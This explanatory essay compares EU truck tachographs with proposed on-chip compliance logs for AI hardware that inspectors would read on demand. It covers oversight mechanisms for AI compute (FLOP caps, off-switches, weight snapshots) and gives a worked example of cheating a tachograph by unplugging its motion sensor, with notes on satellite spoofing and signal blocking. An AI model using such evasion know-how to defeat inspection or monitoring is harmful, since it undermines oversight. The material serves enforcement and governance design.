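# EU digital tachographs as a precedent for compliance logs kept on AI chips and inspected on demand

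## What is a tachograph, and why compare it with a log on an AI chip?

A tachograph is a device in a truck or bus that records how far and how fast the vehicle travels and whether its driver is driving, doing other work, waiting on call or resting. European Union law makes it compulsory so that inspectors can check whether drivers keep to the legal limits on driving time. Those limits exist to prevent fatigue, as the European Commission's *Tachograph* page explains, and to protect working conditions and fair competition between hauliers. New goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes and new passenger vehicles that carry more than nine people, including the driver, must have a tachograph.

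The Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *Digital tachographs* describes the device as a unit the size of a car radio, placed near the driver and wired to a motion sensor on the gearbox. This vehicle unit holds about 12 months of data. Each driver also has a personal smart card, the driver card, which holds at least the last 56 days. Neither sends the state a regular report. The record stays in the vehicle, on the card and in the files of the employer, who must keep it for at least a year. According to the European Union's guide for drivers, *EU rules for working in road transport*, the authorities can check it "anytime and anywhere", at the roadside or at the company's premises.

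Several researchers have proposed something similar for AI chips, the specialised data-centre processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The chip would store a log of its own use, and an inspector would read the log later. The tachograph is a large-scale working example of this arrangement. About six million vehicles carried one at the end of 2010, and operators have had four decades to learn how to cheat it.

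### The driving-time rules and the reward for breaking them

*Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) sets the limits. A driver may drive for nine hours a day, or ten hours on at most two days a week. After four and a half hours of driving, the driver must take a break of at least 45 minutes, either all at once or as 15 minutes followed later by 30. Every 24 hours must also include a daily rest of 11 hours, which can be cut to nine up to three times between two weekly rests. Driving time is capped at 56 hours a week and 90 hours over any two consecutive weeks, so a driver who uses all 56 in one week has 34 left for the next. After six days at the latest, the driver must begin a weekly rest of 45 hours. Every second weekly rest can be cut to as little as 24 hours, but the driver must make up the difference within three weeks.

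The rules have many exceptions. Regular bus services on routes of up to 50 kilometres are exempt, as are fire engines and most craftsmen who carry their own materials within 100 kilometres of base in a vehicle of up to 7.5 tonnes. In exceptional circumstances, a driver may also go an hour over the limit to get home for a weekly rest. A recorded day that exceeds the limit is therefore not always an offence, and the inspector needs to know more about the journey than its length.

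Breaking the limits on driving time is profitable. At an average of 75 kilometres an hour, a delivery 800 kilometres away takes 10 hours and 40 minutes of driving. A driver who obeys the rules must stop after ten hours, rest for eleven and cover the last 50 kilometres the next day. Driving for another 40 minutes instead would get the delivery there eleven hours earlier and free the truck for its next load.

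According to the European Commission's impact assessment *Measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph system* (2011), staff made up 30 to 40% of a transport company's operating costs, and could make up 40 to 50% in the fifteen older member states. Competition was fierce, and in almost every country at least 80% of hauliers had fewer than ten employees. The Commission reasoned that the temptation to cheat grows with the share of wages in a firm's costs. The International Transport Workers' Federation reports that some drivers postpone or shorten their weekly rest to meet delivery demands, earn more or get the vehicle back into service quickly.

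Long driving hours also endanger other road users. In one study that the European Commission cited in 2011, fatigue was the main cause of 6% of truck accidents, and 37% of those accidents were fatal. In American research, fatigue contributed to 30 to 40% of heavy truck accidents, but that includes accidents in which it was not the main cause. Fatigue is hard to prove after a crash, so the 6% figure is probably too low. It is just as hard to detect beforehand, because a truck whose driver has been at the wheel for 14 hours looks like any other. Without a record, an officer who stops the truck has little evidence except the driver's word.

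### From paper disc to smart tachograph

The tachograph has gone through four main stages. The dates below come from the *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants), a guide for inspectors that the Commission funded.

| Generation | Compulsory in new vehicles from | Main change | Deadline for replacement in vehicles on international work |
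|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue | 1986 | Writes on a waxed paper disc | 31 December 2024 |
| Digital | 1 May 2006 | Stores data electronically, in the vehicle unit and on the driver card | 31 December 2024 |
| Smart, version 1 | 15 June 2019 | Adds satellite positioning and a short-range radio link to inspectors | 18 August 2025 |
| Smart, version 2 | 21 August 2023 | Records border crossings and places of loading and unloading | None: this is the current version |

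Each new generation of tachograph spreads slowly, because it arrives with new vehicles and old vehicles last a long time. Four years after the digital tachograph became compulsory, about 1.5 million vehicles had one and the other 4.5 million or so still used paper discs. The replacement deadlines in the last column were meant to speed this up, but they apply only to vehicles that work across borders, so a truck that never leaves its own country can keep its older device.

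Workshops had a backlog, so the Commission recommended that, from 1 January to 28 February 2025, member states impose no penalties for missing the first deadline, according to Busworld Europe's *Two months grace period for tachograph retrofitting* (2024).

Under *Regulation (EU) 2020/1054* (2020), the driving-time rules have also applied since 1 July 2026 to goods vans over 2.5 tonnes in international transport or cabotage (haulage inside one country by an operator from another). These vans need a version 2 smart tachograph. Vans used only for domestic work do not need one, and neither do vans carrying a firm's own goods if driving is not the driver's main job.

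This time there was no general grace period. trans.iNFO's *Van tachograph rules now enforced* reports a survey by Kienzle Automotive, a tachograph supplier, in which more than a third of the affected operators had not finished installing the device by the deadline and 15.6% had not started. The respondents came from a pool of 116 Kienzle customers, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

A rule for AI chips would face the same lag. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI model governance, acknowledges that data-centre chips already in circulation would stay in use for a substantial period after a law required new ones to carry governance hardware.

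### Some terms from computing

Six terms recur in the discussion of chips. An AI chip is a specialised data-centre processor for training or running AI models. Firmware is low-level software, stored on a device, that controls the device's hardware. A training run is the long computation, usually spread over many chips, that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of a training run's size. A hash is a short string that a computer derives from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can attach to data and anyone with the matching public key can check.

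For AI chips, the rough counterpart of driving hours is computation, measured in FLOP. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a separate reporting threshold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could support such rules by producing signed measurements of the computation in a training run. Regulators would then not have to rely only on the developer's own figures. As with the truck, looking at the chip doesn't help, because one used in a forbidden training run last month looks the same as one that wasn't.

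### Three ways to make a device enforce a rule

A built-in limit is a rule that a device enforces itself, with or without keeping a record. For example, heavy trucks in the EU have a speed limiter, which stops the engine from pushing the vehicle past about 90 kilometres an hour. The tachograph warns drivers about exceeding the maximum continuous driving time, according to the summary of the law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, but it does not stop the truck.

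*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for tamper-proof FLOP caps, which would halt a chip once it had done a set amount of computation. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes building an off-switch into the chip, partly to defend against theft and smuggling.

A compliance log is a record of use that a device makes itself and that lets an inspector check whether the owner followed the rules. A log is read on demand if it stays with the device or its owner until an inspector asks for it. A tachograph keeps such a log in a truck. The best-known example for chips is Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in which the chip's firmware occasionally saves a copy of the part of a neural network's weights that is in the chip's memory at that moment. This copy, called a weight snapshot, is evidence of what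 the chip was training. Inspectors then examine a random sample of the owner's chips.

The comparison is imperfect because Shavit's proposal also requires the owner to hand over each snapshot, along with hashes of the training records that explain where it came from. The physical inspections are meant to catch owners who withhold snapshots. A system closer to the tachograph would drop this requirement and rely on inspections alone.

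Routine reporting means that the owner or the device sends usage data to an authority at regular intervals, without waiting for a request. The EU has no such system for driving hours. The closest equivalent in trucking is the posting declaration, a form that an operator files through an EU portal when it sends a driver to work temporarily in another member state. The European Labour Authority's *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles* lists it among the duties that van operators now have to learn. The match is only partial, because operators file the declaration for each job rather than at regular intervals, and it announces work instead of recording it as a tachograph does. *The Open-Weight Paradox* offers a closer example for chips. It proposes that hardware attest at regular intervals that it is complying, and that a licensing or oversight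 authority verify each attestation.

The same FLOP counter could serve all three arrangements. The chip could stop when the count reached a set limit, store the count for an inspector, or send it to an authority every week. The arrangements differ in who holds the count and when anyone else can see it.

### Why keep a log and not report it?

The main reason to keep a log on the chip until an inspector asks for it, rather than send the data to a regulator live, is secrecy. A steady feed of usage data would show when a company was training a large model and roughly how large it was, which rivals would pay to know. The problem is worse between states, because each government would be giving the other a continuous record of a strategic industry. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on checking an AI agreement between rival nations, makes privacy a design requirement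 for that setting. Some AI systems also run without a permanent network connection, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* acknowledges, and a rule that relied entirely on live reporting could not cover them.

The secrecy argument also applies to trucking, because a tachograph record shows where a person was and when. EU law allows this personal data to be processed only to check compliance. When officers read a passing truck's tachograph by radio, they must delete the data within three hours unless it suggests misuse. Because of these limits, an authority learns of a breach late, and only if someone checks the record.

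Writers on AI chips have mostly taken their precedents from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice inspections at random times, in which inspectors check randomly chosen chips for tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a register of chips to states' accounting of nuclear material. Nobody in this literature seems to have used the tachograph as a precedent, so specialists have not yet had a chance to criticize the comparison.

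The tachograph has one clear advantage over nuclear inspection as a precedent for AI chips, which are numerous and mostly owned by private companies. Tachograph inspectors also deal with millions of devices held by private companies, many of which could make money by cheating on any working day, whereas nuclear inspectors deal with a limited number of sites and mostly with governments.

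## How does the tachograph make a record that can be trusted?

A tachograph record begins at the motion sensor on the gearbox. As the gearbox's output shaft turns, the sensor sends electrical pulses along a cable to the vehicle unit, which counts them. The number of pulses per kilometre depends on the vehicle's gearing and tyres. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), which sets the technical rules for smart tachographs, calls this number w. A workshop measures w for each vehicle and enters a matching constant, k, in the vehicle unit, which divides the pulse count by k to get the distance.

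Suppose w is 8,000 pulses per kilometre. At 90 kilometres an hour, the truck travels 25 metres and the unit receives 200 pulses each second. If k is also 8,000, the recorded speed and distance are right. If the workshop had entered 10,000 for k instead, the unit would record only eight kilometres for every ten driven. The driving time would still be right, because it depends only on whether the vehicle is moving.

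The vehicle counts as moving once the unit has received more than one pulse a second for at least five seconds. At 8,000 pulses per kilometre, one pulse a second means a speed of less than half a kilometre an hour, so even a vehicle creeping forward in a queue counts as moving.

In vans with no place for a sensor on the gearbox, a workshop can fit an adaptor that takes its pulses from sensors already in the vehicle.

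### Pairing the sensor with the vehicle unit

Pulses on a wire are easy to imitate, so a vehicle unit works only with a sensor that a workshop has paired with it. The two devices pair automatically once the workshop card is inserted. The unit stores the sensor's serial number and approval number, and the sensor stores the unit's serial number and the date. The unit keeps its 20 most recent pairings, so replacing the sensor leaves a record.

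Pairing a sensor with the vehicle unit requires a workshop card because the secret key is split between the card and the unit. With both halves, the unit can unlock the sensor's own key and set up a new one for later messages between them. A driver who buys a second sensor cannot pair it without a workshop card.

After pairing, the sensor sends its pulses unencrypted and also keeps an encrypted count of them. The unit requests this count at intervals and compares it with the number of pulses it has received. If someone has added pulses to the cable or blocked some, the numbers differ. The international standard ISO 16844-3, listed in *Appendix 11* of the digital tachograph rules, defines the connection.

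If data from the motion sensor stops, or a message fails the authentication check, the unit records a "motion data error". It records a "power supply interruption" if the sensor or the unit loses power for more than 200 milliseconds, but not for the drop in voltage when the engine starts.

Encryption protects the signal only from the sensor onwards, so it cannot show that the gearbox was really turning or that nothing outside the sensor was disturbing it. The rules therefore require a sensor that either is immune to magnetic fields or reacts to them in a way that makes the unit record a fault. A seal also protects the sensor's mounting on the gearbox.

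### How a minute comes to count as driving

The tachograph records four activities but measures only driving. When the vehicle moves, the unit selects driving for the driver and availability (waiting on call) for any co-driver.

When the vehicle stops, the unit switches the driver's recorded activity to work, and a driver who is taking a break has to select it by hand. If the driver does this within two minutes of stopping, the unit backdates the break to the moment of the stop. If the driver forgets, the unit records the break as work, which gives honest drivers a reason to make the selection. But this default doesn't stop a driver from selecting rest and then spending an hour unloading, because the tachograph has no data that contradicts the entry while the truck stands still.

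The unit records one activity for each minute, even if the minute contains several. If the minutes before and after were both driving, the whole minute counts as driving, so a driver who waits at a red light for 50 seconds gains no break. Otherwise, the minute takes the activity with the longest unbroken stretch, or the later one if two are equally long. If a driver moves a truck for 20 seconds in a depot during a rest and promptly selects rest again, the unit therefore records no driving.

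Drivers also work away from the vehicle, when their card is not in the tachograph. When they next insert the card, they can enter work, availability or rest for the time since they removed it. They cannot enter driving by hand, and the entries must not overlap, but they can leave part of the period undeclared. The driver card stores these entries, and the vehicle unit stores only a flag showing whether the driver made any.

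Two other manual entries affect how the tachograph treats movement. A driver can mark a ferry or train crossing, when the vehicle travels with its wheels still, or mark a journey as "out of scope", meaning that the driving-time rules do not require a tachograph for it. While a journey is marked out of scope, the tachograph does not record an event for driving without a card or give warnings about continuous driving time. The out-of-scope entry stays in the record with its date and time, so an inspector can ask whether it was justified.

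A tachograph measures driving time with a sensor, but it relies largely on the driver to declare whether the remaining time was work or rest.

### A second source of motion data

A motion sensor that has stopped sending pulses produces the same driving record as a parked truck. To tell the two apart, the smart tachograph compares the sensor's data with movement calculated from satellite signals. If they contradict each other, it records a "vehicle motion conflict" with its start and end times. The rules also allow manufacturers to add other sources of motion data that do not depend on the sensor. A recorded conflict shows only that two sources disagreed, so someone still has to find out which one was wrong and why.

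The comparison stops when the satellite receiver has no position, during a ferry or train crossing, and during an out-of-scope journey. A missing satellite position counts as an event only after it has lasted for more than three hours of driving. In a version 1 unit without another source, a driver could therefore block the satellite signal for two hours without triggering either the conflict or the missing-position event.

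According to Logistics UK, a British trade association, version 2 devices also contain an internal motion sensor that is independent of both the satellite receiver and the gearbox. If it detects movement while the sensor on the gearbox does not, the unit records a motion conflict. This check works in a tunnel or when someone is jamming the satellite signal.

Satellite data can be faked, because an ordinary navigation signal carries no proof of where it came from and a small transmitter near the truck can imitate it. Galileo, the EU's satellite system, now has Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which adds codes that a receiver can check. Version 2 tachographs use OSNMA to authenticate position and time.

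OSNMA, Galileo's authentication service, was not ready when version 2 tachographs became compulsory in August 2023. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants explain that the first version 2 units worked without it and that a workshop could upgrade them later. Even with OSNMA, a receiver can confirm only that the message came from Galileo. If a transmitter picks up the genuine signal and repeats it a moment later, the codes are still valid, but the receiver may calculate the wrong position.

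The unit also uses the satellite receiver to correct its clock every 12 hours. If the clock and satellite time differ by more than a minute, the unit records that as an event. The clock runs on coordinated universal time (UTC), so a driver who crosses into another time zone does not gain or lose an hour.

### What the tachograph stores, and for how long

The table shows the minimum storage for the main types of data. The figures come from the 2016 rules, except for the current 56 days of activities on the driver card.

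| Data | Vehicle unit | Driver card |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of activity | 365 days | 56 days (28 in the 2016 rules) |
| Places where working days start and end | 365 days | 84 pairs |
| Position after every three hours of driving | 365 days | 252 positions |
| Speed, second by second | Last 24 hours of movement | Not stored |
| Odometer | Every midnight for 365 days | At the start and end of each use of a vehicle |
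| Power interruptions, motion data errors and motion conflicts | The longest on each of the last ten days with such an event, plus the five longest in 365 days | Six most recent of each type |
| Attempts to breach security | Ten most recent of each type | Six most recent |
| Equipment faults | Ten most recent of each type | Twelve most recent |
| Calibrations | The first ever, the first in this vehicle and the 20 most recent | Not stored |
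| Inspections | 20 most recent | Most recent |

The rules define an event as abnormal operation that may come from a fraud attempt, and a fault as abnormal operation that may come from a malfunction. The unit warns the driver about both, so a driver who carries on after a warning would find it hard to claim ignorance.

The log is small because the unit stores changes of activity rather than a continuous stream. A year's record needs room for 93,440 changes, or 256 a day. When the memory is full, new data replaces the oldest.

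The unit does not always keep event records for a year. If the power fails five times in a day, it stores the details of the longest interruption and the number of similar ones. It drops the record of a short interruption after interruptions on ten later days, unless that interruption was one of the five longest of the year. Repeated interruptions, whether from a loose cable or caused deliberately by a driver, could therefore erase evidence of tampering. Copies may survive on the driver card or in files that the employer has already downloaded.

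The smart tachograph records the vehicle's position only at certain points, so the record does not show the full route. Both versions record the position where the working day starts and ends, and after every three hours of driving. The three hours are counted per vehicle, so a change of driver does not reset the count. Version 2 also detects border crossings automatically. For each crossing, it stores the country left, the country entered, the position, the time, the odometer reading and whether the position was authenticated.

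The driver has to enter in the tachograph that loading or unloading is taking place, and the unit then adds the position, time and odometer reading. If the driver makes no entry, the tachograph has no record of the stop as a delivery.

### Signatures and the keys behind them

When someone downloads data from a vehicle unit or a card, the device attaches a digital signature, because a file on a laptop is easy to edit. If the employer later changes an hour of driving to an hour of rest, the signature no longer matches the file. The signature stays with the file, so an inspector can still check the file after the vehicle unit has overwritten its own copy.

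To check a signature, the inspector needs the device's public key and some assurance that the key belongs to a genuine tachograph. A chain of certificates provides this assurance, each one a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a given authority or device.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, operates the European root authority at the top of the chain. The root authority signs a certificate for each member state's certification authority, which then signs certificates for individual vehicle units and cards. The inspector's software uses the root authority's public key to check the national certificate, the national key to check the device's certificate, and the device's key to check the file. An inspector in Spain can therefore verify a Polish driver's card without contacting anyone in Poland.

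The secret keys for pairing motion sensors also come from the root authority, whose policy, published by the JRC, covers how both the keys and the certificates are distributed.

When a driver inserts a card, the card and the vehicle unit use their keys to authenticate each other. A forged card without a valid certificate fails this check. Drivers can read their cards on an ordinary computer, but only a tachograph can write activities to them. The unit also locks the card in place and releases it only when the vehicle has stopped and the data has been saved to the card.

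Three other types of card work in the same tachograph:

- A company card lets an operator download the data recorded while it ran the vehicle, and lock that data against other companies.
- A workshop card opens the calibration functions.
- A control card lets an inspector read the data regardless of a company's lock.

No card is meant to let its holder rewrite past driving. A workshop can change the clock and the odometer reading, but the tachograph records the old and new values with the workshop's name and card number.

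A vehicle unit may operate for 15 years from the date of its certificate, so its cryptography can become outdated while it is still in use. Smart tachographs brought stronger cryptography, but they also had to accept driver cards from the previous generation, and a new unit must use the older methods when it reads one. Workshop cards are an exception, because an old one cannot calibrate a smart tachograph.

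The European Commission also planned for cases where certifiers refuse new equipment because its security mechanisms are obsolete. If no compliant alternative exists, member states can keep approving the equipment, and the Commission must start work within 12 months on restoring the original level of security. In the meantime, trucks would still get tachographs whose security the certifiers had already rejected.

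### Certification, seals and workshops

Anyone who copies the secret key out of a device can forge its signatures, so vehicle units, motion sensors, cards and separate satellite receivers need a security certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. An evaluator checks the product against a protection profile, a published set of security requirements for products of that kind. The JRC's *Digital Tachograph* (2017) is the profile for the smart tachograph's motion sensor. Each evaluation produces a report on one specific product, such as *BogArt Motion Sensor, Version 01* (2016) from TÜViT, a German certification body.

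Security certification is one part of type approval, the process by which a national authority clears a model for sale. The manufacturer also needs a functional certificate, which shows that the device does what the rules require, and an interoperability certificate, which shows that it works with other makers' units and cards. The manufacturer must notify the authority of any change to the hardware, software or materials before using it. A software update must not alter or delete stored driver activities. The cable between the sensor and the unit needs no approval, because the devices at either end provide the security.

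Certification applies to a model as it leaves the factory. Once installed in a vehicle, the tachograph also depends on seals. Installers must seal any connection that someone could otherwise undo without leaving a trace, including the sensor's mounting on the gearbox. A seal should make tampering visible afterwards, though it does not keep a determined person out.

Since 1 March 2022, workshops have had to fit smart tachographs with seals that an independent body has certified to the European standard EN 16882. Before then, seal manufacturers could certify their own. Each seal has a unique number: two characters for the maker and eight for the individual seal. The same number appears on the installation plaque, a plate on or near the tachograph. The plaque also gives the workshop's name, the vehicle's identification number, w, k and the tyre size. Someone who replaces a broken seal with another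 genuine one must therefore alter the plaque too. Seal makers must keep records of whom they sell to.

A mechanic may lawfully break a seal in an emergency or to repair a speed limiter, but must write a statement giving the reason. An approved workshop must then reseal the tachograph, in some cases within seven days. Inspectors can also break a seal if they suspect manipulation.

A workshop checks that the digital record matches the physical vehicle. It must inspect and calibrate the tachograph at least every two years, and also after a repair, a change in the effective tyre circumference, a new registration number or a clock error of more than 20 minutes. To measure w, the number of signal pulses the vehicle produces per kilometre, the workshop drives the empty vehicle at about 50 kilometres an hour over at least a kilometre of straight, level road, or uses a test bench of similar accuracy.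 The recorded distance must be within 2% of the true distance at an inspection and within 4% in use.

The workshop also looks for manipulation devices, compares the seals with the plaque and replaces the seals for which it is responsible. If the unit's memory contains an event that may have put security at risk, the workshop must also check that the sensor on the gearbox is the one recorded in the unit. It keeps its reports for at least two years in case the authorities ask for them.

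All of this gives workshops considerable power over the record. National authorities must approve them and check them regularly. A business eligible for a company card cannot have a workshop card unless there is a good reason for an exception. This rule is meant to stop hauliers from calibrating their own trucks. A dishonest workshop is still a serious problem, because its card is genuine and the unit accepts the values it enters.

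### A day with an unplugged sensor

In this invented example, a driver takes a load about 787 kilometres from Brussels to Berlin in a truck with a version 2 smart tachograph. The truck averages 75 kilometres an hour, and its odometer reads 412,000 at the start. The driver has already used both of the week's ten-hour driving days, so today's limit is nine hours. All times are in UTC.

| Time | What happens | Entry it leaves |
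|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | The driver inserts the card and declares rest until 05:45, then 15 minutes of work | On the card: the rest and the work. In the unit: card insertion, odometer 412,000 and a flag for manual entries. In both: start of the working day in Belgium |
| 06:05 | The driver reports loading | Loading, position in Brussels, odometer 412,000 |
| 06:20 | The truck leaves | Driving |
| 08:12 | It crosses the border near Aachen | Belgium to Germany, position, odometer 412,140 |
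| 09:00 | The vehicle's running total of driving time reaches a multiple of three hours | Position, odometer 412,200 |
| 10:50 | The truck stops, and the driver selects rest 90 seconds later | Rest from 10:50 |
| 11:35 | It leaves again | Driving |
| 12:45 and 15:45 | The running total reaches further multiples of three hours | Positions, odometer 412,425 and 412,650 |
| 16:05 | The truck stops with nine hours of driving on the record, and the driver selects rest | Rest from 16:05 |
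| 16:08 | The driver unplugs the motion sensor | Power supply interruption and motion data error begin |
| 16:10 | The truck leaves for Berlin | No driving entry; a vehicle motion conflict follows |
| 17:40 | It arrives in Berlin | The vehicle motion conflict ends |
| 17:42 | The driver plugs the sensor back in | Power supply interruption and motion data error end |
| 17:45 | The driver selects work and reports unloading | Work; unloading, position in Berlin, odometer 412,675 |
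| 18:15 | The driver takes out the card | End of the working day in Germany, odometer 412,675 |

The driver spent ten and a half hours at the wheel, but the activity record alone shows no breach of the rules. It shows nine hours of driving, with a 45-minute break after the first four and a half, and 100 minutes of rest in the afternoon. The driver was actually driving for 90 of those 100 minutes.

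Other entries in the record contradict the supposed rest. Three events cover that period, and the odometer reads 412,675 in Berlin when it should read about 412,787. The last automatically recorded position, at 15:45, was about 137 kilometres short of Berlin, but the odometer advanced only 25 kilometres after that. An inspector who compares these entries can work out that the truck covered some 112 kilometres with its sensor unplugged.

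The unit does not correct the activity record, however, so the inspector has to make that comparison. A loose plug could cause the power interruption and the data error, and bad satellite reception could explain some conflicts, but the distance is harder to explain innocently. Older digital tachographs do not record positions, so the inspector would need other evidence of where the truck had been, such as a fuel receipt or a delivery note.

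All the data from that day, including the 100 minutes of false rest, would pass a signature check. The vehicle unit recorded rest because it received no pulses and the driver had selected rest, and nobody altered the file afterwards. A signature proves which device wrote a record and that the record has not changed since, but not that the device received true information. If the driver had supplied believable false pulses and matching data from the second source, the record would have been just as false, but its signature would have been valid and the vehicle unit would have logged no events. Likewise, the signature on an AI chip's log could show which chip produced a figure, but not that the figure described what the chip had been doing.

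## How do inspectors read the record?

Inspectors read tachograph records at the roadside and at company premises. A roadside officer checks one vehicle and its driver, going back eight weeks at most. Inspectors at a company's premises can go through a year of files for every driver and vehicle. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), the main law on tachographs, gives them most of the powers they need for both kinds of inspection.

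### Choosing which truck to stop

Officers cannot stop every truck, so they can pick trucks at random or by the operator's risk rating, a score based on its past offences. Smart tachographs have added a third method, remote early detection, in which an officer uses short-range radio to read a few tachograph fields from a passing vehicle.

An officer aims a hand-held or tripod-mounted reader at the centre of the truck's windscreen, near the tachograph's antenna. A patrol car can also carry the reader. Under the European Commission's 2016 technical rules, the tachograph refreshes and encrypts the data every 60 seconds, so a recent copy is ready when the truck comes into range. The tachograph transmits only when a reader requests the data, and the officer needs a control card to decrypt the reply. The reply includes the truck's registration number but not the driver's identity.

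Covering or disconnecting the antenna is an offence. A truck that sends no reply may have a blocked antenna or an older tachograph without the radio link, which is still legal for purely domestic work. EU trucks working abroad have had to have the radio link since early 2025, when the grace period for the first replacement deadline ended.

### The 25 fields

Version 1 of the smart tachograph transmits 19 fields, and version 2 adds six more. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants list them all.

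| Subject | Fields | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and journey | Registration number, current speed, speeding event, whether the driver is driving, time of the data | 5 |
| Cards | Driving without a valid card, valid driver card present, card inserted while driving, second driver card present, last session closed correctly | 5 |
| Possible interference | Motion data error, vehicle motion conflict, number of power supply interruptions, sensor fault, latest attempt to breach security, latest clock adjustment | 6 |
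| Workshop visits | Last calibration, the one before it, first calibration in this vehicle | 3 |
| Added in version 2 | Time of the latest authenticated position; continuous driving time; longest daily driving time in the current and previous shifts; longest daily driving time this week; weekly driving time; fortnightly driving time | 6 |

Many of the fields are yes or no, and the events cover the last ten days. The version 1 fields mostly help an officer find tachographs that someone may have tampered with. Version 2 includes driving times, so the officer can also look for drivers who have driven too long.

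Inspectors need to check even those times. A reading of nine hours and 40 minutes is legal only if the driver still has one of the week's two ten-hour days left, and none of the 25 fields shows how many the driver has used.

Officers therefore use a reading only to select vehicles for a closer look. EU law forbids automatic fines based on a reading, and the officer has to stop the truck and check the suspicion against the full record. If the stop doesn't confirm the suspicion, the officer must delete the data.

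### What five fields could reveal

In the invented example from the previous section, a driver unplugged the motion sensor and drove the last 90 minutes to Berlin while the tachograph recorded rest. Suppose the driver leaves Berlin at 06:00 the next morning and crosses into Poland, where an officer takes a reading at 07:30.

| Field | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply interruptions | 1 | The vehicle unit or the motion sensor lost power once in the last ten days |
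| Motion data error | Yes | Data from the sensor stopped or failed authentication |
| Vehicle motion conflict | Yes | The sensor and a second source disagreed about whether the truck was moving |
| Last calibration | Four months ago | No workshop has calibrated the tachograph since then |
| Longest daily driving time, current and previous shifts | 9 hours | The driver reached the ordinary daily limit exactly |

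Each of the first three values could have an innocent cause, but together they suggest that someone disconnected the sensor while the truck was moving. A repair might have caused the interruption, but the workshop would then have had to calibrate the tachograph, and the last calibration was four months ago. Nine hours of driving is legal, but a driver who wanted to hide additional driving would also stop the recording at about that point.

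That is enough to justify stopping the truck, but it proves very little. The officer cannot tell from these five fields whether the three events happened at the same time, how far the truck travelled during them or who was driving. The officer has to get those answers from the vehicle unit, the driver card and the driver.

### How many authorities have readers

Member states had to equip their inspectors with readers by 18 August 2024. The law requires this only "to an appropriate extent" and sets no minimum number, so a country with very few readers could still claim to comply.

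Some countries' inspectors still lacked remote readers when the deadline arrived, according to Trans.INFO's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries* (2024). The Dutch inspectorate had used readers since August 2021 and Polish inspectors since November 2021. Germany, Denmark, Belgium, France, Italy and Austria followed between 2022 and early 2024. Czech inspectors also had readers. Finland had about one per control station, and the police in Catalonia had just received eight. The Hungarian police had none, and Lithuania expected its first in early 2025.

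Public information on progress since then is patchy. The clearest recent development is in Poland, which has installed its first fixed readers, on the S7 expressway (Interia, *Nowa pułapka na kierowców ciężarówek. Zdalna kontrola działa na trasie S7*, November 2026). A portable reader needs an officer to aim it, whereas a fixed one could read every passing truck that has a smart tachograph. Someone still has to wait further down the road to stop the suspicious ones, so a fixed reader increases the number of readings more easily than the number of checks.

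### The stop

Once the truck has stopped, the officer asks for the driver card and any printouts and handwritten records from that day and the previous 56 days. A driver who has also used a vehicle with a paper-disc tachograph in that period must hand over the discs.

The officer then inserts a control card into the tachograph. This unlocks the stored data and records the inspection. The officer can read the data on the tachograph's display, print it or download it. Printing needs no computer, while downloading takes more equipment but lets the officer check the file's signature and analyse the data with software.

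A driver whose card is lost, stolen or broken may keep driving for up to 15 days, or longer if the vehicle needs more time to return to base. The driver must print the tachograph's data at the start and end of each journey and add any work or rest that it did not record. An officer can look up the card in a national electronic register. These registers are linked across the EU, mainly to stop anyone from getting a second card in another country.

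The officer first checks the record against the legal limits, starting with daily driving time, breaks and rests, then the weekly and fortnightly totals. For days away from the vehicle, the evidence is usually the driver's manual entries, because member states are not allowed to require drivers to carry a form confirming what they were doing.

The officer then checks the events and faults. In the example, three events fall within the recorded rest, and the positions and odometer readings show the missing 112 kilometres. The officer can also ask for other documents, such as the delivery note from Berlin.

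The driver's response to the fault also matters. When a tachograph breaks down, the driver must write down the activities it fails to record, and the operator must have it repaired as soon as circumstances permit. If the vehicle cannot return to base within a week, the operator must have the repair done on the way. A driver with a genuine fault should therefore have a handwritten record of the afternoon. The driver in the example has none, and it would be hard to explain why the fault began just after the truck stopped and ended just after it reached Berlin.

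### From 28 to 56 days

Until 30 December 2024, drivers had to produce records for the current day and the previous 28 days. The period is now 56 days.

The longer period makes the rules on weekly rest easier to check. Drivers have until the end of the third following week to make up for a shortened weekly rest, so an officer may need four weeks of records to tell whether they did. If a check takes place at the end of a calendar week, an officer with four weeks of records can reach a final verdict only on a rest shortened in the first week, while an officer with eight weeks can do so for the first five.

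The change also gives officers twice as long to find each offence. If checks are rare and random, this roughly doubles the chance that a roadside check will cover the day of the offence. Officers are no more likely to recognise the offence, however, and the event fields in the radio reading still cover only ten days. If a driver unplugged the sensor five weeks ago, the truck's radio reading therefore looks normal, even though the evidence may still be on the driver card.

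### Workshops and seals

Some kinds of manipulation are hard to find from the data alone. Officers who reasonably suspect fraud can send the truck to an authorised workshop, which tests whether the tachograph works properly, stores data correctly and has the right calibration values. The officers can also ask for tests designed to find manipulation devices. If the workshop finds one, the authorities may remove the device, the vehicle unit and the driver card as evidence.

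A workshop test works best when the tampering device is still in place. In the example, the driver has already plugged the sensor back in, so the workshop might find nothing wrong with the tachograph. The case would then rest on the stored events and the missing distance.

Officers can also look for themselves, which may mean breaking a seal. Article 22(5) of Regulation 165/2014 allows this if the officer has proper training and, where national law requires it, authorisation. The procedure is as follows:

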